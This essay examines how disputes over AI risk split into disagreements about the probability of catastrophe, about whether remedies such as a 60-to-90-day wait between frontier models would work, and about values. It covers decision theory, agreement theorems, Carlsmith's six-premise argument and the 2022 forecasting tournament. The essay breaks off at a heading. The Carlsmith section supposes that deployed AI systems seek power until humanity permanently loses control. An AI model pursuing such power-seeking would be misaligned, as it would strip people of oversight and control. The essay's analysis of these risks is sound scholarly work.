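# Separating disputes about probability from disputes about policy in AI risk debates

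## What people disagree about when they disagree about AI risk

Disputes about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) mix questions about how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be, what is worth giving up to avoid one, and whether a given law or pause would make one less likely. These questions have different kinds of answer, but two people who disagree about any of them can sound to a bystander as if they are having the same argument. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have tried to separate the questions using forecasting tournaments, studies that opponents run together, structured conversations, joint statements and surveys. In one 2023 study, two groups who had each spent dozens of hours on the subject gave probabilities of an AI catastrophe this century that differed by a factor of more than 100.

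One proposal shows how the questions get mixed together. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for a US law on frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence. One clause would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, opposed the plan. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he called it "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and startups can't.

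Amodei worries that models will soon be able to build their own successors without human help, with each generation speeding up the next, a process engineers call recursive self-improvement. He argues in the essay that a waiting period would "prevent it from accelerating out of control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, and Amodei maintains that even this keeps a new model from immediately working on the next generation.

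Part of the disagreement may be about what the proposal covers. Sacks complained that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses are now making. But the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026) points out in the newsletter post *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*, and the wait would apply only to significantly more capable models. Sacks may expect the rules to spread, or he may have read the plan differently. Neither possibility concerns how dangerous AI is.

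### Three sources of one quarrel

Even if Amodei and Sacks agreed on exactly what the law would require, they could still disagree for at least three reasons.

They might hold different credences in catastrophe. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, such as 5% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting collapse, though studies differ on what counts. Sacks does seem to doubt that catastrophe is likely. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quoted him as saying of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, went further. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes him giving "a 0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world.

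Huang's figure covers about four years. Someone could consistently put the risk at nearly zero by 2030 and 10% by 2100, so the figure is weaker evidence of his overall view than it first appears. His case also doesn't depend on the figure, because he thinks that safety is mainly an engineering problem, that existing law should hold companies to account, and that the executives asking for new rules really want relief from the old ones. Even if he came to accept a 10% risk, he might well still oppose the wait.

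People's estimates of the probability of catastrophe also don't reliably predict whether they support the 90-day wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would almost certainly kill everyone, and they have called for a global ban on advanced AI. They would presumably see a 90-day wait as a token measure, so they could end up voting the same way as Huang on Amodei's clause.

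The next possibility is that the two men disagree about how well the remedy would work. A conditional credence is the probability a person gives to one claim supposing that another is true. Each man has one for catastrophe if the wait becomes law and another for catastrophe if it doesn't, and the difference between them is how much he thinks the wait would reduce the risk. Some critics think a slowdown wouldn't help because it can't happen, a view that is compatible with being terrified of AI. When Anthropic floated an earlier idea of a pause in mid-2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*) that it was "literally impossible" and that Elon Musk, for one, would never slow down.

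Conditional credences also matter because an unconditional one includes a guess about policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to people who picture AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He is surely right at least that someone who says 5% because she expects strict laws and someone who says 20% because he expects none may agree entirely about what would happen in either case, and disagree only about whether strict laws will pass.

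Last, they might differ in values, that is, in what they think matters and how much. No observation can settle such a difference by itself. People may disagree about how many years of economic growth a given cut in risk is worth, whether people who don't yet exist count as much as people who do, and whether a government should have the power to block private research. Amodei's outline includes such a power, and someone who prizes liberty could accept all his probabilities and still reject it.

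The philosopher Nick Bostrom has shown how much hangs on that last question. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people now alive. He supposes that they have on average 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately carries a chance *x* of killing everybody, then launching raises life expectancy, compared with never launching, whenever

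$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%. Most people who hear "97%" assume a trick. The arithmetic is fine, and the work is being done by the 1,400 years and by the decision to leave out future generations. Replace the 1,400 with 60, for a superintelligence that adds only 20 years of life, and the threshold drops to 33%. Put future generations back in and the conclusion can reverse: Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, if one counts everybody who might ever live, even very long delays can be best so long as they lower existential risk.

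Besides launching superintelligence now or never, we could delay it by 90 days. By Bostrom's count, about 170,000 people die every day. If the delay postponed a benign superintelligence by the full 90 days, and that superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths, some 15 million people would die because of the delay, or about 0.2% of the people now alive. So someone who counts only the living, and counts each life equally, should support the delay if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than roughly 0.2 percentage points, which is a small reduction. In Bostrom's timing model, where the risk falls as safety research proceeds, it is best to launch immediately when the starting risk is low and to delay by up to several years when it is high, though he warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

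Bostrom doesn't claim that these are the right values. Replying to critics of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he described the stance as one component of a more plausible view, not the one he would endorse all things considered. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position accelerationism and finds it "abhorrent" "given the present circumstances". Although this sounds like a disagreement about values, his judgment depends on what the circumstances are, which is a question of fact, so strong moral language is poor evidence that a dispute is a moral one.

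### Disputes that survive agreement about the odds

A common way to separate disputes about policy from disputes about probability is to stipulate the probability. For example, we might ask two people who disagree about AI what governments should do if the chance of catastrophe were 10%. If their answers still differ, they have a conditional policy dispute, meaning that they disagree about what should be done if a stated belief about the risk were true.

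Values usually don't fully explain the disagreement that remains at this point. Imagine two legislators who both put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, count only the living, and accept the 0.2-point bar. One votes for the wait and the other against. The first thinks the wait would lower the chance of catastrophe to 8%. The second thinks it would lower it only to 9.99%, because companies will find loopholes or because 90 days is too short to discover anything wrong with a model. He might even say 11% if he expects the delay to hand the lead to a less careful country. The legislators agree about the danger and about what matters. Their dispute is about the probability of catastrophe with the wait in force, which fewer people think to ask for.

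Dave Karpf, a scholar of politics and the internet, disagrees with Amodei in a way that could rest on a prediction or a principle. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) responds to an earlier essay in which Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Karpf agrees that commercial racing makes serious harm more acute, and calls the present contest between a few companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he rejects the idea that the industry should police itself, least of all under the guidance of the man who is winning. He may be predicting that companies in a race will write themselves lax rules. If so, a good record of self-regulation should soften his objection, and so should Amodei's November essay, which asks for the rules to have the force of law. Or he may believe that unelected executives have no business setting the pace however well they do it, in which case no record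 would change his mind. He may hold both views, and his agreement with Amodei about racing doesn't show which matters more to his objection.

Amodei combines judgments about probability and policy in a single sentence. He writes that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that AI can be built safely. "Infeasible" is a credence about politics, while "undesirable" depends partly on how he weighs the benefits and the threat from rival states. His belief that safe AI is possible is another credence, and he adds in brackets what would follow from losing it: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a conditional policy, stated in advance by someone with the power to carry it out, which is more than most participants in this debate offer. It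 would be more useful if he had said how far his confidence would have to fall, or what evidence would lower it.

### Turning a claim into a question

Asking two people for probabilities helps only if both are estimating the same event. Giansiracusa also told Scientific American that there was "zero chance there will be a slowdown". Whether he was wrong depends on what "slowdown" means. By September Musk had backed the direction of Amodei's call, and by the end of November Anthropic had delayed its next model's pre-training (the long first stage of learning from a very large body of data) by at least six weeks. If one company delaying one model is a slowdown, there has been one. If the word means binding limits on the whole industry, there hasn't, since VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Both readings are fair, so two people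 who bet on opposite sides of his claim in June could each have thought in December that they had won.

Forecasters say that a question resolves when it gets a definite answer that lets them score the forecasts. Before "there will be a slowdown" can resolve, someone has to specify whose conduct counts, how much delay is enough, the deadline, and who decides. For example, the question could be whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind will each state publicly before 1 July 2027 that they have delayed training a frontier model by 30 days or more to improve its safety. This wording still has gaps, since a company could delay for commercial reasons and cite safety. But two strangers reading the same press releases would probably agree on the answer, which isn't true of the original claim.

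Questions about remedies also need a condition. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. One could ask whether, if Congress enacts a 90-day wait before 2028, METR will put that speed-up below 1.5 times at the end of 2029. Amodei and Sacks could both answer, and their answers would help show whether they expect the wait to work. If Congress doesn't enact the wait, the question lapses and nobody learns who was right.

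Precise questions, such as those about press releases and speed-ups, don't directly measure the outcomes people fear, so someone who loses a bet on one can reasonably reply that it never mattered much. The question that does matter is nearly useless for comparing forecasters' accuracy. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to guide a vote in 2027, and if the outcome is human extinction, nobody will be left to check it. Much of the ingenuity in this field goes into finding questions that resolve within a few years and that both sides would accept as evidence about the long run.

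### Where the methods came from

The methods have three main roots. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, tired of exchanges in which critic and author each restated their position, promoted what he called adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views design or carry out a study together. In a well-known case, published in 2001, he and Ralph Hertwig ran joint experiments on errors in reasoning about probability, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Another psychologist, Philip Tetlock, spent two decades collecting and scoring political experts' forecasts, then co-led a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers took part, and Tetlock's team called the most accurate, about the top 2% in each year, superforecasters. Most of the questions resolved within a year, so it is unclear how well superforecasters would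 do on a question about 2100. The third method, double crux, was taught at workshops in the 2010s by the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Two people look for a question that is a crux for both, meaning that its answer would change each person's view of the main dispute.

These methods can be judged by whether they locate a disagreement and whether they narrow it. A method locates the disagreement if an outsider could say afterwards how much of it comes from credences about the danger, how much from credences about the remedy, and how much from values. It narrows the disagreement if the two sides finish closer together than they started. A method can do either without the other. Amodei and Sacks might discover that their whole disagreement depends on whether a wait would drive development abroad, and each remain as sure of the answer as before. Two other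 people might drift towards the same number because it is awkward to keep disagreeing with someone pleasant, without learning what had separated them.

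## What decision theory says about splitting a disagreement

Locating a disagreement requires an account of how credences and values combine into a decision. Decision theory studies how someone with given beliefs and aims should choose, and its standard rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

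### When a gap in credences matters

Let *p* be a person's credence in catastrophe if nobody adopts a policy, *r* the share of that risk that the policy removes, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *c* the cost of the policy, which people pay whether or not a catastrophe was on its way. Without the policy the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss is (1 − *r*)*pL*, plus *c*. So the person should support the policy when

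$$pL > (1-r)pL + c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p\,r\,L > c.$$

Dividing both sides by *rL* gives the break-even credence, above which the policy is worth its cost:

$$p^* = \frac{c}{rL}.$$

The 0.2-percentage-point threshold for a 90-day delay, which came from Bostrom's count of deaths, follows from this rule when *L* is everyone now alive and *c* is 0.2% of them.

Suppose that a policy removes a tenth of the risk and costs 0.001 of the loss in a catastrophe, with *L* set to 1. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *r* or *c* for a real AI law. The break-even credence *p*\* is then 0.001 / 0.1, or 1%. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median credence in catastrophe was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. Someone at 20% would support this policy and someone at 0.12% would oppose it, and the difference in their credences explains the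 disagreement. If the cost were 0.0001, the break-even credence would fall to 0.1% and both would support the policy, even though one credence is still more than 160 times the other.

If two people agree on *r*, *L* and *c*, they will vote differently only when the break-even point lies between their credences. People who vote the same way can still value a policy very differently. For the person at 20%, the cheap policy is worth 200 times its cost. For the person at 0.12%, it is worth about 1.2 times its cost, and he would vote against it if he came to think that it removed 8% of the risk instead of 10%.

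People with the same credence can also disagree, as the two legislators did over *r*. Like the legislators, everyone in the table below puts the risk at 10%.

| Person | *r* | *L* | *c* | *p r L* | *p*\* | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the original figures | 0.1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1% | For |
| Doubts the remedy | 0.005 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 20% | Against |
| Doubts the remedy, but counts future generations | 0.005 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.2% | For |
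| Cares more about what the policy gives up | 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 20% | Against |

The person who doubts that the policy works and the person who objects to its cost have the same break-even credence, so raising the risk estimate to 25% would persuade both of them. But a study showing that the policy works would persuade only the first person.

The formula treats *p* and *r* as separate, but people's estimates of them are often linked. Someone whose *p* is high because she thinks the technical problem is very hard will, for the same reason, have a tiny *r* for a short delay. A legislator who expects the delay to raise the risk has a negative *r*, so he wouldn't find the delay worthwhile however high his *p*.

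Jones (2025) puts figures into a model of this kind in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts from the $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. He takes a 1% risk of extinction and cautiously assumes that spending 1% more on safety would reduce that risk by 0.01% of its level. Spending about 1.8% of GDP (0.01 × 1% × 180) could then be worthwhile even for people who care nothing about future generations. His full model makes more generous assumptions about what money can do, and its optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. That figure drops to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk, instead of half, is removable at any price. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, and falls to zero if the risk is 0.1%.

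In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk from AI, even on the estimates of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the risk is very small. They conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". But they compare this with a world where the money makes a good outcome certain, which amounts to setting *r* at 1. Someone who shares LeCun's credence and thinks safety research achieves little has no reason to pay that much.

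### Why votes and bets don't reveal beliefs

In Jones's model, halving the risk cuts the best level of spending from 15.8% of GDP to 8.3%. Halving the value of a life, to $5 million, has the same effect because the model uses only the product of the risk and the value of a life. Someone who recommends spending 8.3% might think the risk is half the baseline or might value survival half as much, and the recommendation alone doesn't show which.

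The same goes for votes. If one person has *p* = 20% and *L* = 1, another has *p* = 2% and *L* = 10, and they agree about what each policy would achieve and cost, they will vote the same way on every AI bill. Their voting records therefore can't show that one thinks catastrophe is ten times more likely than the other does.

An economist would naturally try to separate the disputants' probabilities from their values by offering them bets. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage showed that if a person's choices among gambles obey certain axioms, we can infer from those choices a single set of probabilities and a utility for each prize. But Savage had to assume that a prize is worth the same to the person however the world turns out. Economists call this assumption state-independent utility, and it often fails.

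Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes a woman whose husband is completely paralysed. She believes he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. If it would be worth twice as much, she should pay up to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18 cents, for a small bet that returns a dollar if he recovers. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to her whether or not he recovered would infer that she put the chance at about 18%.

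No set of bets on the recovery itself solves this problem. Suppose an observer attributes to her a false credence *q*. If the observer also multiplies her utility for everything that might happen if he recovers by *p*/*q*, and for everything that might happen if he doesn't by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), the expected utility of every bet is unchanged, so her choices fit *q* as well as they fit *p*. An earlier draft of the same paper, *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), states the general result. Savage conceded in correspondence that the difficulty was serious, but wrote that "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

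Human extinction is especially hard to bet on because a bet that pays out afterward is worthless to everyone. A person who is 99% sure of extinction and a person who thinks it impossible will both refuse to pay a penny for it.

Tsakas proposes a way round the problem for ordinary cases. The woman learns that doctors gave her husband either an experimental drug or a placebo, with equal chances. She then bets on which he got, once supposing that he recovers and once supposing that he doesn't. Given his state of health, she doesn't care which it was, so her stake in his recovery doesn't distort these bets. If she puts the placebo at 25% after a recovery and at 56.25% after no recovery, Bayes' theorem gives back her original 10% probability that he recovers. The method needs someone to settle the bet in every outcome, so it can't work for extinction, though it might work for smaller AI disasters.

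A wrong split between beliefs and utilities still predicts every choice correctly, so some theorists have replied that the error doesn't matter, which is fair if the aim is prediction. But a legislator who asks an AI executive about the danger wants the executive's credence, to combine with her own values. To get it, she has to ask for *p*, *r*, *L* and *c* one at a time and rely on honest answers, because a false answer carries no penalty.

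### Why two honest people might be expected to agree

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) considers two people who have the same prior, meaning the same credences before they take in any evidence, and who then learn different things. It proves that if their resulting credences in an event are common knowledge, those credences are equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition: both know the figures, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. If two people honestly state their credences and the figures differ, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail.

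A small game shows how this can happen. A dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and asks Alice and Bob for the chance that it is a 1 or a 4. Alice learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is the 4. Both know these rules. The card is in fact the 1. Alice says 1/2. Bob knows only that it isn't the 4, so he says 1/3. Alice says 1/2 again. Bob can now infer that the card is low, because if it were high, Alice would have used his answer to rule out the 4, leaving only the 3, and said 0. He moves to 1/2, so they agree after sharing only their probabilities.

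If Alice and Bob share a prior and there are finitely many things either might know, repeatedly telling each other their probabilities and updating always brings them to agreement eventually. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) recounts the proof, by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis in 1982. Once their probabilities stop changing, both openly recognise that the truth lies in some set of possibilities. Alice would give the same probability whatever she had privately learned within that set, so her probability must equal the average over the whole set. The same is true of Bob, and since they share a prior, their averages must be equal.

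In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson asked whether the conversation might take so long that real people could be excused for still disagreeing. He found that on the order of 1,000 very short messages are enough to bring two people within 10 percentage points of each other nine times out of ten, however much each of them knows. His method of computing the messages is far too slow to use, however, so limits on thinking may still excuse disagreement. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that large disagreements remain impossible even when common knowledge holds only approximately.

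When two people go on disagreeing about the chance of an AI catastrophe after a long and candid exchange, at least one of the theorem's assumptions doesn't hold for them. They may still have information they haven't shared, in which case more discussion should help. Much of what people know about AI is hard to put into words, such as an engineer's feel for how models fail, but the theorem doesn't require them to explain it, because the probabilities they state already reflect it.

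Two people who disagree may have started with different priors. Aaronson questions this explanation. If one person's career or kindergarten teacher caused the difference, then the two shared a prior before that influence and have had different experiences since. Tracing the difference back far enough leaves only genes, and he finds it odd to stand by an opinion that you would have reversed with different genes. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that the usual arguments for a common prior show at most that rational people have one, but Aumann's agreement theorem also requires that they know what it is.

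People may also disagree because somebody is reasoning badly. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson attribute typical disagreements to random influences on belief and to each person's prior belief that he reasons better than others. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, studied people who want to be perfect reasoners but lack the computing power. Under some mild conditions, they can agree to disagree about a question only if they also disagree, at least as strongly, about how large their errors are on average. If this applies to AI forecasters, two of them who have shared all their arguments may really be disagreeing about which of them is the better judge, and more facts about AI won't settle that.

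The theorem applies to *p* and *r*, which are credences, but not to *L* and *c* insofar as these depend on what someone cares about. Taylor and Bosworth (2020) observe in *Agreeing to Disagree Politically* that people who reason perfectly and agree on every fact can still disagree about politics.

### What to expect from a discussion

Someone who sets up a conversation between opponents usually hopes that both will move towards the middle. Neither of them can consistently expect to do so. Suppose that a person's credences obey the laws of probability and that she updates them correctly on what she learns. If some piece of evidence *E* may or may not turn up, her present credence in a claim *H* is

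$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not }E)\,P(H \mid \text{not }E).$$

The two conditional credences on the right are the ones she will adopt if *E* turns up and if it doesn't, and the weights are how likely she thinks each is. Her present credence is therefore the weighted average of her possible future credences. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst pictures a bar with weights at the opinions she might come to hold, which balances at her present opinion. Someone at 5% might think there is a 10% chance of an alarming result that would move her to 23%, and a 90% chance of a reassuring one that would move her to 3%. If she expected her future credence to average 10%, her credence should already be 10%.

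The rule constrains the two camps differently. Someone at 0.12% must think there is at most a 1% chance that any discussion will bring him to 12% or more, since otherwise the average of his possible later estimates would exceed 0.12%. Someone at 20% can consistently expect about an 80% chance of finishing at 0.12%, provided she expects to be nearly certain of doom in the remaining cases. A sceptic who expects not to change his mind much may therefore be coherent, and an organiser shouldn't mistake this for stubbornness.

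If two people share a prior, each should expect the other to move, on average, to the estimate they have just stated. Aaronson imagines that Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. She should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. Her figure is the right answer for someone with her evidence, and Bob knows that, so he should depart from it only because of what else he knows. Hardly anyone behaves like this, which is some evidence that people don't treat each other's opinions as the theorem requires.

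When two people have different priors, each still expects evidence to move the other toward her own view, but by less. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) proved this in *Information Validates the Prior*, and showed that each expects better evidence to move the other further. Suppose Alice puts the probability of a catastrophe at 20% and Bob puts it at 1%, and a test gives the right answer 90% of the time. Alice expects the result to raise Bob's credence to about 2.2% on average, and Bob expects it to lower Alice's to about 9.9%. Both therefore expect their 19-point gap to shrink. Yet if the test predicts a catastrophe, Alice goes to 69% and Bob to 8%, and the gap widens to 61 points even though both have updated perfectly. A study that finds its participants further apart afterwards may therefore not have found any irrationality.

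In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) tested whether people expect what the theory predicts. They asked about 600 Americans online for their credences in factual statements, such as that rhino horn is made of the same protein as hair. In one version, participants had to predict how the average credence of earlier participants had changed after a hint that was right 65% or 90% of the time. Participants who shared the earlier group's starting credence predicted little or no overall shift. Those with a different credence predicted that the group would move towards theirs, as the theory implies, but barely more for the accurate hint than for the poor one. Participants also thought others were more rigid than they really were. The questions had known answers and participants didn't talk to each other, so the result may not carry over to arguments about AI. If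 it does, people may be giving up on persuasion too early.

The rule doesn't limit how far a discussion might move someone in a direction she can't predict. It also doesn't apply to a person who expects fatigue or politeness to move her, since that isn't learning. She can predict that her credence will drift, but she has no reason to trust the result.

### One credence as a chain of six

A single probability of catastrophe combines many beliefs, and people can separate them just as they split a decision into *p*, *r*, *L* and *c*. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans using a realistic picture of how power works. He breaks the argument that such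 systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, and gives each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Conditional credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
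| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, which will not reassure critics who doubt that such probabilities mean anything definite.

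The chain of premises lets a critic identify which steps they dispute. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the risk is at least 5%, thinks that number is much too low, and tries to pinpoint where he and Carlsmith disagree. The comparison is also easy to calculate, because the ratio between two people's totals is the product of the ratios at each step. But the disagreement may not come from any single step. If one person gives each of six premises 76.5% and another gives each 32.6%, their totals are 20% and 0.12%. Those totals differ more than 160-fold, although the two people differ by less than a factor of 2.4 at each step. With many forecasters, researchers can look for the steps that matter by variance decomposition, which divides the spread in a set of forecasts among its sources.

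Not all of the six premises are purely beliefs about what will happen, either. Whether humanity's loss of power would be a catastrophe depends partly on how good a future the AI systems would create, and so on what makes a future good. Someone who thinks that losing power would not be very bad could put 20% on that premise and get a total of about 1%, without disagreeing about any event. Their *p* would then include a value judgment that belongs in *L*.

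Yudkowsky calls his more general objection the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each 50%, and arrived at about 2%. Trump passed the first four, and prediction markets then gave him 74% for the last two together, where Silver's method implied 25%. Yudkowsky blames several habits. People find it hard to imagine how much they would revise their view of the world if the early stages had surprised them. They forget that there may be other routes to the outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so each additional stage lowers the estimate. Ten stages at 70% each give 2.8%, and twenty give less than 0.1%.

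Carlsmith anticipated this objection and accepts part of it. Catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, so he treats his product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. He defends using more steps by arguing that very few premises can hide how many conditions an argument depends on, and that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. He also redid the estimate with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weaker support than it seems, because he already knew the answer and tried to keep his figures consistent across the versions. A better test would have different people estimate the short and long versions.

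Yudkowsky had cited a multi-step estimate by the software engineer Jeff Kaufman as an egregious case. Kaufman replied that his probabilities had been conditional all along, and asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. One commenter, who had made predictions for Tetlock's forecasting project, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Neither point resolves the worry about surprise, which is most serious where a chain of conditional probabilities would be most useful. For example, a sceptic who thinks that dangerous systems will be easy to make safe has to suppose that he was wrong about that before he can estimate whether people would contain the damage, and his estimate may still reflect his original optimism.

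One safeguard is to ask each person for an overall probability before showing them the steps. If someone gives 20% overall but her probabilities for the steps multiply to 5%, at least one of those figures isn't what she believes, and it is too early to attribute her disagreement with someone else to any single premise.

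## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk

Before 2022, estimates of the overall probability of an AI catastrophe came from individuals, such as Carlsmith, or from small surveys whose questions didn't match. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, put the same questions to 169 people and then offered them money to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with Josh Rosenberg and the economist Ezra Karger, organised the tournament.

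Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological threats, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate, and 15 who study long-run risks in general. Some accounts reverse the two totals, including a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. But the same summary counts 88 superforecasters who answered the questions on AI, which is impossible if there were only 80.

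Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

### Four stages and three kinds of payment

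Karger described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Participants began by forecasting alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts on separate teams and asked everyone to discuss the questions and revise their forecasts. After that they merged the teams so that the two groups argued with each other directly. In the last stage each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants gave reasons as well as numbers throughout, and wrote more than five million words.

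All participants answered a core set of questions about the risks from AI, nuclear war and other sources by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also each got a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events, such as the cost of the largest AI training run. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered outcomes ranging from annoyance to extinction. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a world population below 5,000.

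For the nearer questions, the organisers set money aside to reward accuracy in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster who wants the best expected score should state her real credence. A simple rule of this kind fines her the square of the distance between her forecast *q* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If her credence is *p*, she expects a fine of

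$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2,$$

which is smallest when *q* = *p*.

A scoring rule like this gives forecasters little incentive to be accurate on a question about 2100. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to collect. If it survives, the penalty is 0.0009 for a forecast of 3% and about 0.00001 for a forecast of 0.38%, so on a $1,000 stake the better forecaster wins by 89 cents.

The organisers therefore added reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for accurately predicting other people's answers. On each long-run question, participants gave their own credence without pay, then could earn money by predicting the superforecasters' and the experts' answers. The institute had tested the idea on 1,500 members of the public. A third forecast without any reward, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for matching a panel of superforecasters. The two paid groups did about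 equally well, and both beat the unpaid group. However, that test used short-run questions with known answers, and the XPT's headline figures are mostly the unpaid credences.

Persuasion earned money too. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash prizes.

### The medians

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100 at the end of the tournament. The expert figures in the AI rows come from the roughly 30 AI specialists who answered, while those in the other rows come from experts of every kind.

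| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

We can use the two AI rows to split the disagreement about extinction into steps, as Carlsmith did with his premises. Dividing the probability of extinction by that of catastrophe gives the rough chance that an AI catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone, which is about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. The eightfold gap on extinction therefore combines a factor of 5.6 from disagreement about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity and a factor of only 1.4 from disagreement about what happens next. Ratios of medians are crude, since no single forecaster necessarily gave both figures, but the difference between the two factors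 is large enough to be informative.

The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about some risks but not others. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, and they largely agreed about global warming. For extinction from nuclear war, the specialists gave 0.5% and the superforecasters 0.07%. Scott Alexander's blog post *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) notes that the groups agreed wherever there was clear past data and disagreed about things that had never happened.

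Participants who gave high odds for one kind of disaster tended to give high odds for the others. Karger thinks this may reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is. Some people may simply be too pessimistic or too optimistic, and he concedes that the data can't distinguish these explanations. Participants who expected AI to worsen biological and nuclear threats may also have raised their estimates for all three risks.

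### How far anyone moved

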